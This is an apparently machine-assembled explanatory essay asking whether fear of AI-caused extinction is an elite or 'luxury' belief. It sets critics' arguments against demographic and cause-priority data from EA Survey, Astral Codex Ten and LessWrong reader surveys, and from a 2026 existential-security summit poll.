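# Is fear of AI doom an elite belief? What surveys of effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety workers show

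## What does it mean to call fear of AI doom an elite belief?

AI doom concern is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence has a real chance of causing human extinction or permanent human disempowerment. It is a form of concern about existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It differs from worry about jobs, bias or misinformation, though one person can hold all of these concerns. Critics say that AI doom concern belongs to a small, affluent, highly educated and mostly male circle, and some treat it as the belief of a social class. They mix up three separate questions: who belongs to certain communities, who in society holds the fear, and whether the fear is justified.

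### The communities and how surveys reach them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, with AI risk among its main causes. The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers around the discussion site LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (formerly Slate Star Codex). The AI safety community includes people who work on, fund or campaign for efforts to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. These groups overlap, but many safety researchers are neither effective altruists nor rationalists.

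Most of what is known about the make-up of these groups comes from self-selected samples, made up of people who chose to answer. Cremer and Kemp (2021) cite an example from a neighbouring movement in *Democratising Risk*. In 2007 the World Transhumanist Association, whose members favour using technology to go beyond human biology, collected 760 responses from its membership. Men made up 90% of the respondents, and the median age was in the low thirties. These figures describe only the members who responded. If men were more likely than women to respond, the association was less than 90% male, but no one could tell that from the responses.

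Pollsters weight a poll using known facts about the population. Suppose graduates make up 40% of a country's adults but 50% of a poll's respondents. The pollster counts each graduate's answer as 0.8 of a response (40 divided by 50) and each non-graduate's as 1.2 (60 divided by 50), so that graduates have the same share of the weighted total as they do of the country's adults. This corrects only the imbalances the pollster knows about. No census of effective altruists exists, so nobody can weight a survey of them in the same way.

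### Henderson's luxury beliefs

The most pointed version of the charge that fear of AI doom is an elite belief calls it a "luxury belief", a concept from Rob Henderson, a writer on social class who trained as a psychologist at Cambridge. In a 2019 account quoted in the sociologist Jay Livingston's *Old Whine, New Bottle* (2019), Henderson argues that fashionable products have become affordable and no longer mark out the rich, so the upper classes have turned to opinions instead. He defines a luxury belief as an idea or opinion that gives upper-class people status "at very little cost" to themselves and often harms the classes below them. The standard example is "defund the police". In *Status Anxiety and Social Class*, a City Journal interview, Henderson pointed to a 2020 survey in which the wealthiest Americans supported the idea most and the poor supported it least.

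Henderson's familiar examples concern policing, drugs and marriage. Applying the concept to AI doom concern extends it to a new case, and the extension works only if four conditions hold:

1. The people who hold the belief are upper class.
2. People outside that class hold it less.
3. Holding it brings status at little cost.
4. Its costs fall on poorer people.

Evidence that a movement's members are upper class does not show that other people don't share their belief. Ten thousand graduates could campaign about AI in a country where millions of people without degrees have the same fear. Community surveys show what share of the campaigners are graduates, but a poll of the whole population is needed to find out whether graduates are more afraid than everyone else.

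"Upper class" also needs defining. Henderson has tied it to attending an elite university and having a parent with a degree, which describes perhaps one American in a hundred, while the survey evidence for particular luxury beliefs uses much broader income bands. In YouGov's figures, 32% of people earning $100,000 or more supported defunding the police, compared with 22% of those earning under $50,000, so most of the higher earners did not hold the belief attributed to their class. The concept can also be applied selectively. Support for harsh sentencing fits it fairly well, since the rich can afford good lawyers, yet it seldom appears on lists of luxury beliefs.

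The economist Bryan Caplan has a more basic objection. In *What's Really Wrong with "Luxury Beliefs"*, he argues that the expected harm to a person from holding a political opinion is the harm they would suffer if the policy won, multiplied by the probability that their own support makes it win. That probability is close to zero for nearly everyone, whether a Harvard PhD or a high-school dropout, so the expected harm is too, and the opinion is not a luxury that only elites can hold. One reply is that elites run institutions and so have more than one vote's worth of influence. This reply has some force for AI, where a few hundred researchers, funders and officials might change what companies build, but little for an ordinary blog reader who worries about extinction.

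Livingston objects that opinions usually signal membership of a group, and that people of every class use them this way. This fits AI doom concern better than Henderson's account does. Among rationalists, knowing the arguments about AI marks a person as an insider, whatever their income. Noah Smith, an economics writer, gives a simpler explanation in *Are "luxury beliefs" a real thing?*: ideological commitment takes free time, and people with full-time jobs and children have less of it. If reading long essays about superintelligence is a leisure activity, affluent readers could be overrepresented among the worried even if no one is seeking status.

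### Status and cost in the case of AI

Concern about AI doom may not bring status in Silicon Valley. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (Qureshi, 2026) is an interview with a journalist who studies San Francisco's AI subcultures through long off-the-record conversations. Sun said that accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, have turned "doomer" almost into a slur against people who would slow or regulate the technology. The word suggests a passive pessimist who would have kept everyone on the farm and blocked the Industrial Revolution. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produced the interview, calls "doomer" Silicon Valley's lowest-status label in its written summary, but that ranking is not Sun's. People there admire founders of disruptive companies. Sun thinks these attitudes push impressionable young people away from safety work and towards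 making AI more capable.

That is one reporter's impression of one community, published by an organisation with roots in effective altruism and some interest in the story. According to the same summary, technical safety research is better insulated from the stigma, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. In *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026), a columnist in The Spectator Australia makes nearly the opposite claim to Sun's, that scaremongering about existential risk is a "surefire way" for a tech founder, an academic or a failed politician to become a public intellectual. Both may be right about different audiences, but a belief that is admired by one audience and ridiculed by another is a poor marker of class. At most, concern about AI doom confers status within particular circles, as Livingston's account would predict.

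It is harder to settle who bears the consequences of the belief. Persuasion's *Luxury Beliefs Are Real* quotes Henderson as also saying that the holder of a luxury belief "is sheltered from the consequences". A rich supporter of police abolition, for example, can live somewhere safe. But nobody can move away from human extinction, so if the doom belief is true, its holders are exposed along with everyone else.

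If the fear is false, a needless slowdown would deprive people of AI's benefits, and this is the best case for calling the fear a luxury belief. If cheap AI doctors and lawyers arrive ten years late, people without good human ones lose much more than people who have them. *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* makes a related point about people who oppose AI on aesthetic grounds, arguing that such opposition is classist if the gains from automating knowledge work go mainly to the less well-off. That argument depends on who would actually gain. Almost all the AI researchers Sun interviewed expected mass job displacement within a few years, with young people hit especially hard, and a slowdown would give those workers time. It would also cost the wealthy owners of AI companies money. So the burden of slowing AI could fall more on the rich or on the poor, depending on how AI's gains and losses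 would otherwise be shared out, and on whether "slowing" means a moratorium or some paperwork for large developers.

### Whose harms get attention

Critics who have written about AI doom mostly don't use Henderson's vocabulary, and they don't all mean the same elite. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, made an early version of the criticism in a 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. In a passage that Boing Boing reproduced, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an artificial apex predator. For people who already face bias, Crawford wrote, "the threats are here", in algorithms that sort and judge them. The essay called the existential worry a distraction from that discrimination. *Panic and Privilege*, on the Computer History Museum's site, offers a more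 psychological explanation, that men who had always been the smartest on the block felt threatened by something that might be smarter.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven linked outlooks, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace much of the drive towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that the movement to build AGI harms marginalised groups and concentrates power while using the language of safety to evade accountability.

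The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were eugenicists, but the correlation coefficient they developed is still valid. A community of affluent men could likewise be frightened for vain reasons and still be correct. Origins do matter to someone who accepts AI doom only because clever people do. That person should ask whether those people would believe it whatever the evidence. If they would, that is a reason to stop deferring to them, but not a reason to reject their arguments. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the label "TESCREAL" explains anything, and it does group people racing to build AGI with people trying to stop them. Torres regards the two camps' visions of the future as more or less identical, but they take opposite positions on the immediate question of whether to build AGI.

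The claim about attention is easier to defend because it does not depend on the fear being false. People notice dangers that could affect them, so a field drawn from a narrow group may neglect harms to others. Whether talk of extinction crowds out work on discrimination is a separate empirical question. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* considers extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but grants that the debate draws policymakers' attention to AI safety. It also warns that such an emotive issue may backfire.

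### A narrow field without a mandate

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote about the field of existential risk while working at research centres devoted to it in Oxford and Cambridge. They use "elite" in two senses. The first, which they take from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, is a group that holds decision-making power and that random selection from the population would be unlikely to produce. The second is the everyday one, a small group with outsized money and influence. Cremer and Kemp find that the field fits both. Its main centres are in a few elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area, and its money comes largely from technology fortunes. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential.

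One argument is about accuracy and rests on theoretical work and simulations by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which diverse groups of problem-solvers beat more uniform groups of individually better ones. The other is about legitimacy. It holds that decisions about which risks humanity should run belong to everyone who would bear those risks, so a small group with unusual values has no mandate to make them alone.

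Cremer and Kemp concede that representativeness "says nothing" about whether the field's philosophical pillars are right or wrong. The argument that a more diverse field would be more accurate is about cognitive diversity, which a survey of gender and degrees measures only loosely. Members of a uniform group tend to make the same errors, but they might as easily underrate the danger as exaggerate it. A defender can add that specialists are unrepresentative in every niche, and that law-making brings in other interests later. This defence works for academic seminars, but less well for proposals that would affect everybody, such as the ubiquitous surveillance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed as a guard against catastrophic inventions.

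They also direct their criticism at a "techno-utopian approach", which is narrower than fear of AI doom in general. It counts a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe even if humanity lives on comfortably for a billion years, a view few people share. They accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, and they fault the field for too rarely asking how to stop dangerous technologies. The last complaint fits poorly with the luxury-belief argument, in which elite alarm deprives the poor of AI's benefits, because it describes an elite too reluctant to halt AI. None of this weakens their demand for a democratic mandate, which would apply equally if the danger were real.

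### An appetite for apocalypse

The columnist in The Spectator Australia means a different elite, high-status liberals. Responding to a documentary about the former Google executive Mo Gawdat, the columnist argues that the educated elite has an "inexhaustible appetite for secular millenarianism" and has moved on from climate to AI. The columnist adds that this elite has a motive, because the remedies are regulation, committees and think tanks, which would create "more jobs for people like them". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, likewise describes cult-like beliefs behind the industry's claims about superintelligence, but says that mainstream debate now treats many conclusions drawn from them as settled fact, which would mean those conclusions have spread well beyond a small group.

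There is little historical support for the "educated elite" part of the claim. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), the closest premodern match for technological apocalypse is the popular millenarian movement of Christian societies, which people could join without a university education. A taste for doom may be real without being specific to any class. The argument that people fear AI doom because their jobs depend on it has the same weakness as other arguments from origin, because a motive for holding a belief doesn't make the belief false. Fire inspectors, for example, earn a living from a real danger.

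The column's remaining argument is about track record. Elites panicked over the printing press and television, and some climate forecasts failed. That is a fair reason to demand specific evidence. The argument is weaker against forecasts of extinction than against forecasts of lesser disasters, because nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of extinction. It is also an argument about forecasts, so it would be just as strong if factory workers had made them.

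### Doom as a sales pitch

Several articles from autumn 2026 associate the fear with a still higher elite, billionaires. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, was responding to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who had all just called for slower AI development. Lennard argues that, whether or not they mean it, talk of existential risk is convenient for them because it draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons just as public opposition is growing. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), adds the commercial logic that a machine powerful enough to end humanity must also be worth enormous investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes much the same case to Fortune's business readers, and Ball, in *We’re all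 going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

Some of the evidence supports the sales-pitch argument, which holds up as an account of corporate messaging. Sun told Qureshi that for about five years the leading labs have used messages that emphasize risk to attract talent and investors, which is why their reassurances now sound like backtracking.

Commercial interest does not explain where the fear comes from. Bostrom was publishing on existential risk in 2002, long before companies were selling chatbots. In 2023, hundreds of people, including academics, signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A Non Cynical Reading of AI Risk* asked at the time why the academics would sign if it was all business. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most influential pessimists, skipped high school and college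 and has no degree, according to a profile in Arc. The very rich also disagree with one another. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) recounts that Google's co-founder Larry Page, then worth about $120 billion, reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Lennard also mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, which counts against the idea that the warnings were a sales pitch, though a few days of share prices prove little about anyone's motives.

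## Who answers the Effective Altruism Survey, and which of them put AI first?

The luxury-belief charge holds only if the people who fear AI doom are upper class. The best evidence about the class of effective altruists is the EA Survey. It began in 2014, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that grew out of the movement, now runs it. The latest edition, from 2024, was open to anyone with even a loose connection to effective altruism, and 2,078 people took part. Many skipped some questions, so the percentages are based on different numbers of answers.

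Men made up 68.8% of those who gave their gender, women 26.3%, and people who were non-binary or described themselves in another way 4.9%. Three-quarters of respondents were white and about a tenth Asian. The median age was 31. Politically, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 4.5% on the right or centre-right, and 7.3% called themselves libertarian.

Almost 30% had attended a university ranked in the world's top 25, apparently counting only the 1,652 people who named a university. That would be about 495 people, or at least 24% of all respondents, since some of the 426 who named no university may also have attended a top-25 one. If they were as likely to have done so as everyone else, the share of the whole sample would be almost 30%.

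*EA Survey 2019 Series* (Dullaghan, 2019) reported that 94% of respondents had a degree or were studying for one, and that 46% had reached master's or doctoral level.

| Survey year | Men | White | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.9% | no figure | 25 |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 83.4% | 28 |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 78.0% | 29 |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 75.0% | 31 |

The sample has become older and less white, but the share of men has hardly changed since 2018. Women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of early ones. Either the movement now recruits a larger share of women, or women leave sooner than men.

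In 2024, 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States and 13.5% in the United Kingdom, down from 39% and 16% in 2019. Another 32% lived elsewhere in Europe, most often in Germany (7.0%) and the Netherlands (5.8%). Only about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, half of them in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. London had the most respondents of any city (6.7%), followed by the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7%). Most people who answer the EA Survey live outside the movement's main hubs, although Cremer and Kemp were right that the institutions studying existential risk cluster in a few places.

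### How many are white men?

The movement is often described as "overwhelmingly white male", and the 2024 results imply that between 43.8% and 68.8% of respondents were white men. The results show that 68.8% were men and 75% were white, but not how many were both. The two shares add up to 143.8%, so at least 43.8% of respondents must be in both groups, and the share of white men can't exceed the share of men.

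If gender and ethnicity are independent, meaning that men are as likely to be white as everyone else, the share is 0.688 × 0.75, or about 52%. The 2019 survey offers a way to test that assumption. In that year 70.9% of respondents were male and 86.9% chose "white", which multiply to 61.6%. Dullaghan counted the people who were both and got about 62%. So the best estimate for 2024 is that white men are roughly half of respondents. (The 2019 count included people who chose "white" along with another ethnicity, so some of the drop from 62% to 52% comes from a change in counting.)

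"Mostly male" and "mostly white" are accurate, but "overwhelmingly white male" is an exaggeration. About 45% of respondents live in Europe, where most countries have large white majorities, so a sample that is 75% white is less unusual than it would be if all respondents were American.

### Income and family background

The 2024 demographic results contain no income figures. One reader asked for them, pointing out that common advice in the movement, such as taking career risks or pledging large donations, may assume financial security that newcomers lack. The most recent figures come from the 2020 survey, which asked about income in 2019, before the pandemic.

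About 1,400 people reported their income that year. *4 Donation*, Rethink Priorities' technical supplement to the survey, gives a median of $33,000, with the middle 80% between $1,000 and $130,000. Much of that spread comes from students, who were nearly a third of the sample. The median was $4,000 for undergraduates and $60,000 for full-time employees, the middle 80% of whom had incomes between $14,000 and $182,000. By country, the median was $50,000 in the United States, $36,000 in the United Kingdom and $17,000 in Germany.

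These figures are hard to compare with the pay of other graduates of the same age. The figure for full-time employees mixes countries with very different wages, and the figure for Americans mixes employees with students. A fair comparison would need figures for Americans in full-time work, which the published tables don't give separately. The income bands in YouGov's poll on defunding the police allow a rougher comparison. About half of the American effective altruists had incomes in the poll's lowest band, under $50,000, though many of them were young and could expect to earn more.

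Giving in the movement is far more concentrated than these medians suggest. The donation report from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* shows that six people with incomes of $1 million or more gave 35% of all the donations that respondents reported. It also cites an estimate that about 60% of the movement's giving, which then totaled some $420 million a year, went through Open Philanthropy. Critics have a strong case if by "elite" they mean the people who fund AI safety work, but a much weaker one if they mean the typical member.

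The demographics section of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked respondents whether they were in the first generation of their family to attend university. This is the closest evidence of what class they grew up in, which a degree or salary doesn't show. Overall, 17.2% were first-generation students, including 11.5% of US residents and 20.5% of UK residents. Among American students in 2011–12, 33% had parents who had not attended college. The comparison is imperfect because some respondents living in the US studied elsewhere and first-generation students have become rarer over time. Still, the gap is wide, and the share among US respondents is slightly lower than at Harvard, where it is about 15%.

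The same survey asked whether money or unstable employment had been a major worry for the respondent's family during childhood. Only a small minority answered "often" or "always". Rethink Priorities cautions that this is not a standard question, so the answers can't be compared with the general population's, and that the answers may partly reflect how anxious the respondent is.

Henderson's strict definition of upper class requires having attended an elite university and having a graduate parent. If "elite" means one of the world's top 25 universities, at most about 30% of respondents can meet it. Most effective altruists are therefore not upper class in this sense, though the share who are could easily be ten or twenty times the share among Americans in general. The typical effective altruist seems to come from an educated family and to have a good degree and an ordinary professional salary.

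### How highly AI risk ranks

About 1,850 people answered the 2024 survey's questions on cause prioritisation, which asked how much of the movement's resources each problem deserved, on a five-point scale from no resources to "top priority". AI risks got the most "top priority" answers (35%), followed by global health and poverty (30%), animal welfare (21%) and biosecurity (15%). Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that around 70% of respondents rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and that the same was true of global health and poverty.

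About two-thirds of effective altruists did not call AI a top priority, and the movement as a whole rates global health and poverty as highly as AI risks. In 2015, global health and poverty was far ahead. The average ratings for AI risks and animal welfare have climbed steadily since each was added to the survey, and they are the only two to have risen since 2022.

These ratings measure priorities rather than fears, and the question did not ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% might still put AI first because so much is at stake and few people work on it, and someone who expects catastrophe might rate it low because they believe donations can't prevent it. "AI risks" could also cover harms well short of extinction. A high rating is reasonable evidence of concern about AI doom, but not of how strong that concern is.

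### Which members put AI first

The overall make-up of the movement is little help in explaining why some members worry about AI, because members who put global poverty first belong to the same highly educated, mostly male group. Comparing members with one another is a better test of the class thesis. Suppose that, of 100 effective altruists, 30 went to elite universities and 35 put AI first. If university has nothing to do with it, about 10 or 11 of the elite graduates should put AI first. If AI doom concern is a class belief, the number should be much higher, perhaps 20. A survey of the movement's make-up can't distinguish these cases, because it would find 30 elite graduates in every 100 members in both.

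A class effect that is strong in society at large could look weak in this test, because few effective altruists are poor or lack a degree. Those who do join may also be unlike other people from their background. But if richer or more privileged members were no more concerned about AI than other members, defenders of the thesis would have to explain why class affects who joins the movement but not how concerned members are about AI.

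Priorities within the movement differ most clearly by engagement, which respondents rated for themselves on a five-point scale. Those in the top two categories rated AI risks, animal welfare and building the movement higher than less engaged respondents did, and rated climate change and global poverty lower. In a separate question, respondents divided the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. The highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, which concern humanity's long-run future or global catastrophes, including AI, compared with 29.7% from the less engaged.

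Differences between demographic groups were much smaller. Ballan reports that women and non-binary people rated climate change, mental health and global poverty somewhat higher than men did. Men gave slightly more of their imaginary budget to longtermist causes, and ethnicity made no substantial difference to how people divided theirs.

The 2022 results give critics a little more support. In *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, Elsey and Moss compared each person's average rating for longtermist causes with their average for "neartermist" ones, such as global poverty and mental health. They used a regression to estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. Men, white people and younger people favoured longtermist causes more, although the effect of ethnicity was slight. Engagement again had the largest effect. Among the highly engaged, 47% gave their top rating only to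 longtermist causes and 13% only to neartermist ones. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26% and 31%.

This fits Crawford's complaint about affluent white men better on gender than on affluence. In the 2020 survey, respondents who rated a longtermist cause at least as highly as any other had a median income of $29,000, compared with $38,000 for the rest, which is the opposite of what the complaint would suggest. The two groups' mean incomes were nearly equal, at $62,000 and $59,000 respectively, with a few very high earners pulling up both.

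Age could account for much of the difference in medians, since younger people earn less and also lean longtermist. The longtermist category also includes pandemics and nuclear war, not just AI. Still, the donation report from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* describes a similar pattern. Less engaged respondents tended to have higher median incomes, and more engaged respondents were more often students. The people most likely to put AI first had less money on average at the time.

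But a student's income is a poor guide to class, since an Oxford undergraduate living on $4,000 a year may have wealthy parents. The regressions on cause prioritisation include age, gender, ethnicity, student status and engagement, but not income, degree level, university or parents' education. The survey has collected data on all four at one time or another, so researchers could check whether first-generation students care less about AI than classmates whose parents have degrees. So far, the evidence counts against a link between current income and prioritising AI, but it doesn't settle whether class origin matters.

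Abstract beliefs predict support for AI work better than most demographic traits. In 2024, respondents rated AI risks more highly if they accepted longtermism, were comfortable supporting work with a low chance of success but large potential benefits, or expected most of the future's value to lie in the experiences of digital minds. Those who wanted the movement to defer to mainstream experts rated AI lower. This fits Livingston's idea that opinions mark group membership, since people mostly encounter these views inside effective altruism.

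It is unclear whether spending more time in the movement persuades people that AI is dangerous, or whether people who already think so get more involved because the movement offers them jobs and colleagues. Class could also affect who becomes highly engaged, if affluent people find it easier to take an unpaid internship or move to London. A regression that holds engagement constant would then hide that part of class's effect on whether people put AI first. The 2019 income data show no sign of this, but they don't measure family wealth.

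### Who is missing from the survey

There is no census of effective altruists, so researchers can only estimate who is missing from the survey. Rethink Priorities' 2020 donation report cites past estimates that only about 40% of very highly engaged effective altruists complete it, as do about 20% of members of Giving What We Can, who pledge to give away a tenth of their income. High earners may be too busy to respond, which would make the movement look poorer than it is, but people who donate a lot may be keener to answer questions about money.

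People with only a loose connection to the movement are probably the least likely to respond. They are also less interested in AI, so the survey likely overstates how much the whole movement cares about it. The published averages for the 2024 budget question imply that about 57% of the people who answered it were highly engaged. If the true share in the movement were 20%, the average allocation to longtermist causes would fall from 35% to about 32%, and the allocation to causes that help people in the near term would rise from 37% to about 43%, widening the gap from 2 points to about 11.

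The shrinking sample is another problem. The number of people who answered the gender question fell by 41%, from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. The number of men fell by 39% and the number of women by 47%, so the share of men rose.

After a reader suggested that left-wing members had quit because of the movement's scandals, Rethink Priorities traced people who had taken the survey in 2022. Left-wing respondents were only slightly more likely than centre-left ones to be missing from the 2024 survey (77% against 73%). But 27% of the left-wing respondents who did return now described themselves as centre-left, so at least some of the political shift came from people changing their answers. The rise in AI's rating since 2022 might likewise come from members who changed their minds or from AI sceptics who stopped answering, and we can't tell which from the published averages.

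## What do surveys of rationalist readers and AI safety workers add?

The EA Survey asks how people would divide a movement's resources, so it shows their priorities better than their fears. Scott Alexander's reader survey is a better measure of fear because it asks directly about existential risk from AI. It also reaches thousands of people who have never joined a movement.

Alexander ran the early surveys of LessWrong users, starting in 2009, and by 2014 was also surveying readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. The blog's survey grew from 649 respondents in 2014 to more than 8,000 by 2018, and continued after the blog became Astral Codex Ten (ACX) in 2021. The number of respondents has since fallen, to 5,981 in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) and 5,975 in its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025). Alexander launched another edition in 2026, but the latest detailed figures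 are for 2025.

Astral Codex Ten emails every subscriber about its reader survey. According to *Take the 2025 ACX Survey*, it takes 20 to 30 minutes, and five randomly chosen respondents win a year's subscription. Alexander uses the answers to learn who reads the blog and to test ideas from psychology, such as birth order effects. As with the EA Survey, respondents choose whether to take part, but they qualify by reading the blog, whatever they believe.

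### Who reads these sites

In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025), Screwtape, the pseudonymous organiser of recent LessWrong surveys, compared ACX readers with American adults. The General Social Survey (GSS) is a long-running study of the US population. The table adds the 279 people who answered LessWrong's 2024 survey.

| | ACX, 2025 | LessWrong, 2024 | US adults (GSS), 2024 |
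|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 87.8% | 91.6% | 44.6% |
| White | 86.8% | 77.9% | 70.3% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 87.7% | 70.4% | 36.1% |
| Mean age | 38 | 32 | 50 |

The comparison is rough. Men are nearly half of American adults, so the GSS figure of 44.6% men suggests that Screwtape used the raw answers without weighting them. Screwtape also relied largely on AI-generated code for the analysis and tells readers to be suspicious of it. And many ACX readers aren't American. One of them calculated in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that almost 75% of respondents came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. But none of these problems could explain gaps of 43 percentage points in gender or 52 in education. The readership is even more male than the EA Survey's sample, which was 68.8% men.

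Just over half of ACX respondents had a graduate or professional degree. About 63% were employees, 9% were self-employed and 11% were students. Their incomes are harder to compare with other people's, because the GSS measure Screwtape charted them against had nobody earning more than $200,000, which Screwtape found suspicious.

LessWrong's survey gives income figures, but only 153 people answered the question. Their median income was $65,000, and the middle half of answers ran from $20,000 to $140,000. The median is about twice that of the 2020 EA Survey, though the years differ and nearly half of the LessWrong sample skipped the question. About 58% of respondents worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI. Half lived in the United States, 7% in the United Kingdom and 7% in Canada. The table gives sex at birth. On the gender question, 81% were cisgender men and 12% were women, including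 transgender women.

LessWrong's sample has shrunk from 3,083 in 2016 to 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. Screwtape ran the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), which stayed open into January 2026. LessWrong's index of survey posts, *Surveys*, still listed no results for it in June 2026.

The people who do respond are unusually active. In 2024, 27% of them had written a post that reached the front page, and Screwtape does not believe that share holds for users in general. Agreement between the LessWrong and ACX surveys is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because Screwtape's *2022 Survey Results* (2023) shows that 48% of LessWrong respondents had taken that year's ACX survey too.

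### How worried the readers are

Alexander asked readers, "How would you describe your opinion on existential risk from AI?" They answered on a five-point scale:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 (most worried) | 17% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 1 (least worried) | 13% |

The average answer was 3.1, almost exactly the middle of the scale. About 43% were on the worried side and 35% on the unworried side. Screwtape labelled the top answer "extremely worried" and the bottom one "not at all worried" to match the GSS. Someone who answered "4" could think the chance of extinction is 3% and find that alarming, or could think it is 40%.

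In the GSS, 68% of Americans were somewhat or extremely worried about AI taking over many jobs. This doesn't show that ordinary Americans are more frightened of AI than ACX readers are. The two results can't be compared, because a person can be sure that AI will take their job without ever having thought about extinction.

LessWrong's 2024 results are less helpful on this point, even though the site is more closely associated with the subject. Respondents gave probabilities for several things, including alien life and a flat Earth, but not for extinction caused by AI. Among 236 people, the median estimate for global catastrophic risk was 30% and the mean was 39%. These figures don't isolate fear of AI, because they also cover risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

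### Reading, belonging and believing

Most ACX readers don't fully identify with the communities that critics have in mind. In the 2025 survey, 12% said they were effective altruists and 13% said they were rationalists or "Less Wrongers". Even if all the effective altruists were among the 43% of respondents on the worried side, that would leave 31% of respondents, or about seven in ten of the worried, who did not call themselves effective altruists. However, another 34% said they were "sorta" effective altruists, and they could make up all of that 31%.

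Even on LessWrong, many users don't consider themselves part of the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. Asked whether they belonged to it, 24% of respondents said yes, 29% said "sorta" and 47% said no.

The demographics of ACX readers are little help in distinguishing the worried from the unworried. About 12% of respondents were not men. Even if all of them were worried, at least 72% of the worried would be men, and even if none of them were worried, at least 65% of the unworried would be. The same minimums apply to the share of graduates in each group, because about 12% of readers lack a bachelor's degree. A critic would be right to describe the worried readers as mostly male graduates, but the description also fits the readers who think the danger is overblown.

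The most visible members of a community can also mislead outsiders about the rest. Alexander had the impression that ACX commenters overwhelmingly wanted harsher punishment for crime. But Astral Codex Ten reported that in the 2025 survey, 86% of readers wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. Alexander called these readers the silent majority. Something similar could be true of AI, since the people who write long posts about extinction are probably more worried than the people who read them.

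### Does class predict worry among readers?

None of these figures show whether richer or better-educated readers worry more, and no one, including Alexander, appears to have published an analysis of that question. It would not be hard to do. About 5,500 people agreed to share their answers, and the public file lists each person's response on AI risk alongside their income, education, sex and country. To protect privacy, Alexander rounded ages to the nearest ten years, capped incomes at $1 million and deleted countries with fewer than ten respondents, but these changes would have little effect on a study of class.

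The sample is large enough to detect fairly small differences. It includes roughly 660 women and 4,800 men, so the gap between the percentages of women and men who are worried would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The margin would be about 3 points for the gap between readers with graduate degrees and those who stopped at a bachelor's. If 50% of readers earning over $200,000 were worried and only 35% of those earning under $50,000 were, the difference would be clear in the data.

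Low earners include many students, though, and young people may worry more or less than older people for reasons unrelated to money. A fair test would compare full-time workers of similar age in the same country, then compare them again while holding constant whether they identify as effective altruists or rationalists. If a gap between rich and poor readers disappeared in the second comparison, that would suggest income was linked to joining one of these communities, and membership to worry about AI.

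Studying only readers could also hide a real class difference in the wider population, or even make it appear reversed. Suppose graduates often find the blog through colleagues, while people without degrees mostly find it because they are already interested in AI. The non-graduates in the sample would then be more worried than non-graduates in general.

### The people who work on AI risk

Concern is nearly universal among people who lead work on existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field. In February 2026, the organisers of that year's summit asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The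 middle half of answers lay between 14% and 50%. Nine people put the probability at 70% or more, and nobody put it below 5%.

The question did not mention AI, though people usually quote such numbers as estimates of AI doom. One respondent's answer included nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant, so two people who expected the same future could have given very different answers. One put extinction itself below 10% and thought that a future in which humans had lost control might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

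Who was invited matters at least as much as the wording. Someone who concludes that AI poses almost no existential risk is unlikely to build a career on preventing it, and even less likely to become a leader in the field and be invited. The median of 25% is therefore a poor guide to what well-informed people in general think. Surveys of AI researchers who don't specialise in safety are more useful for that.

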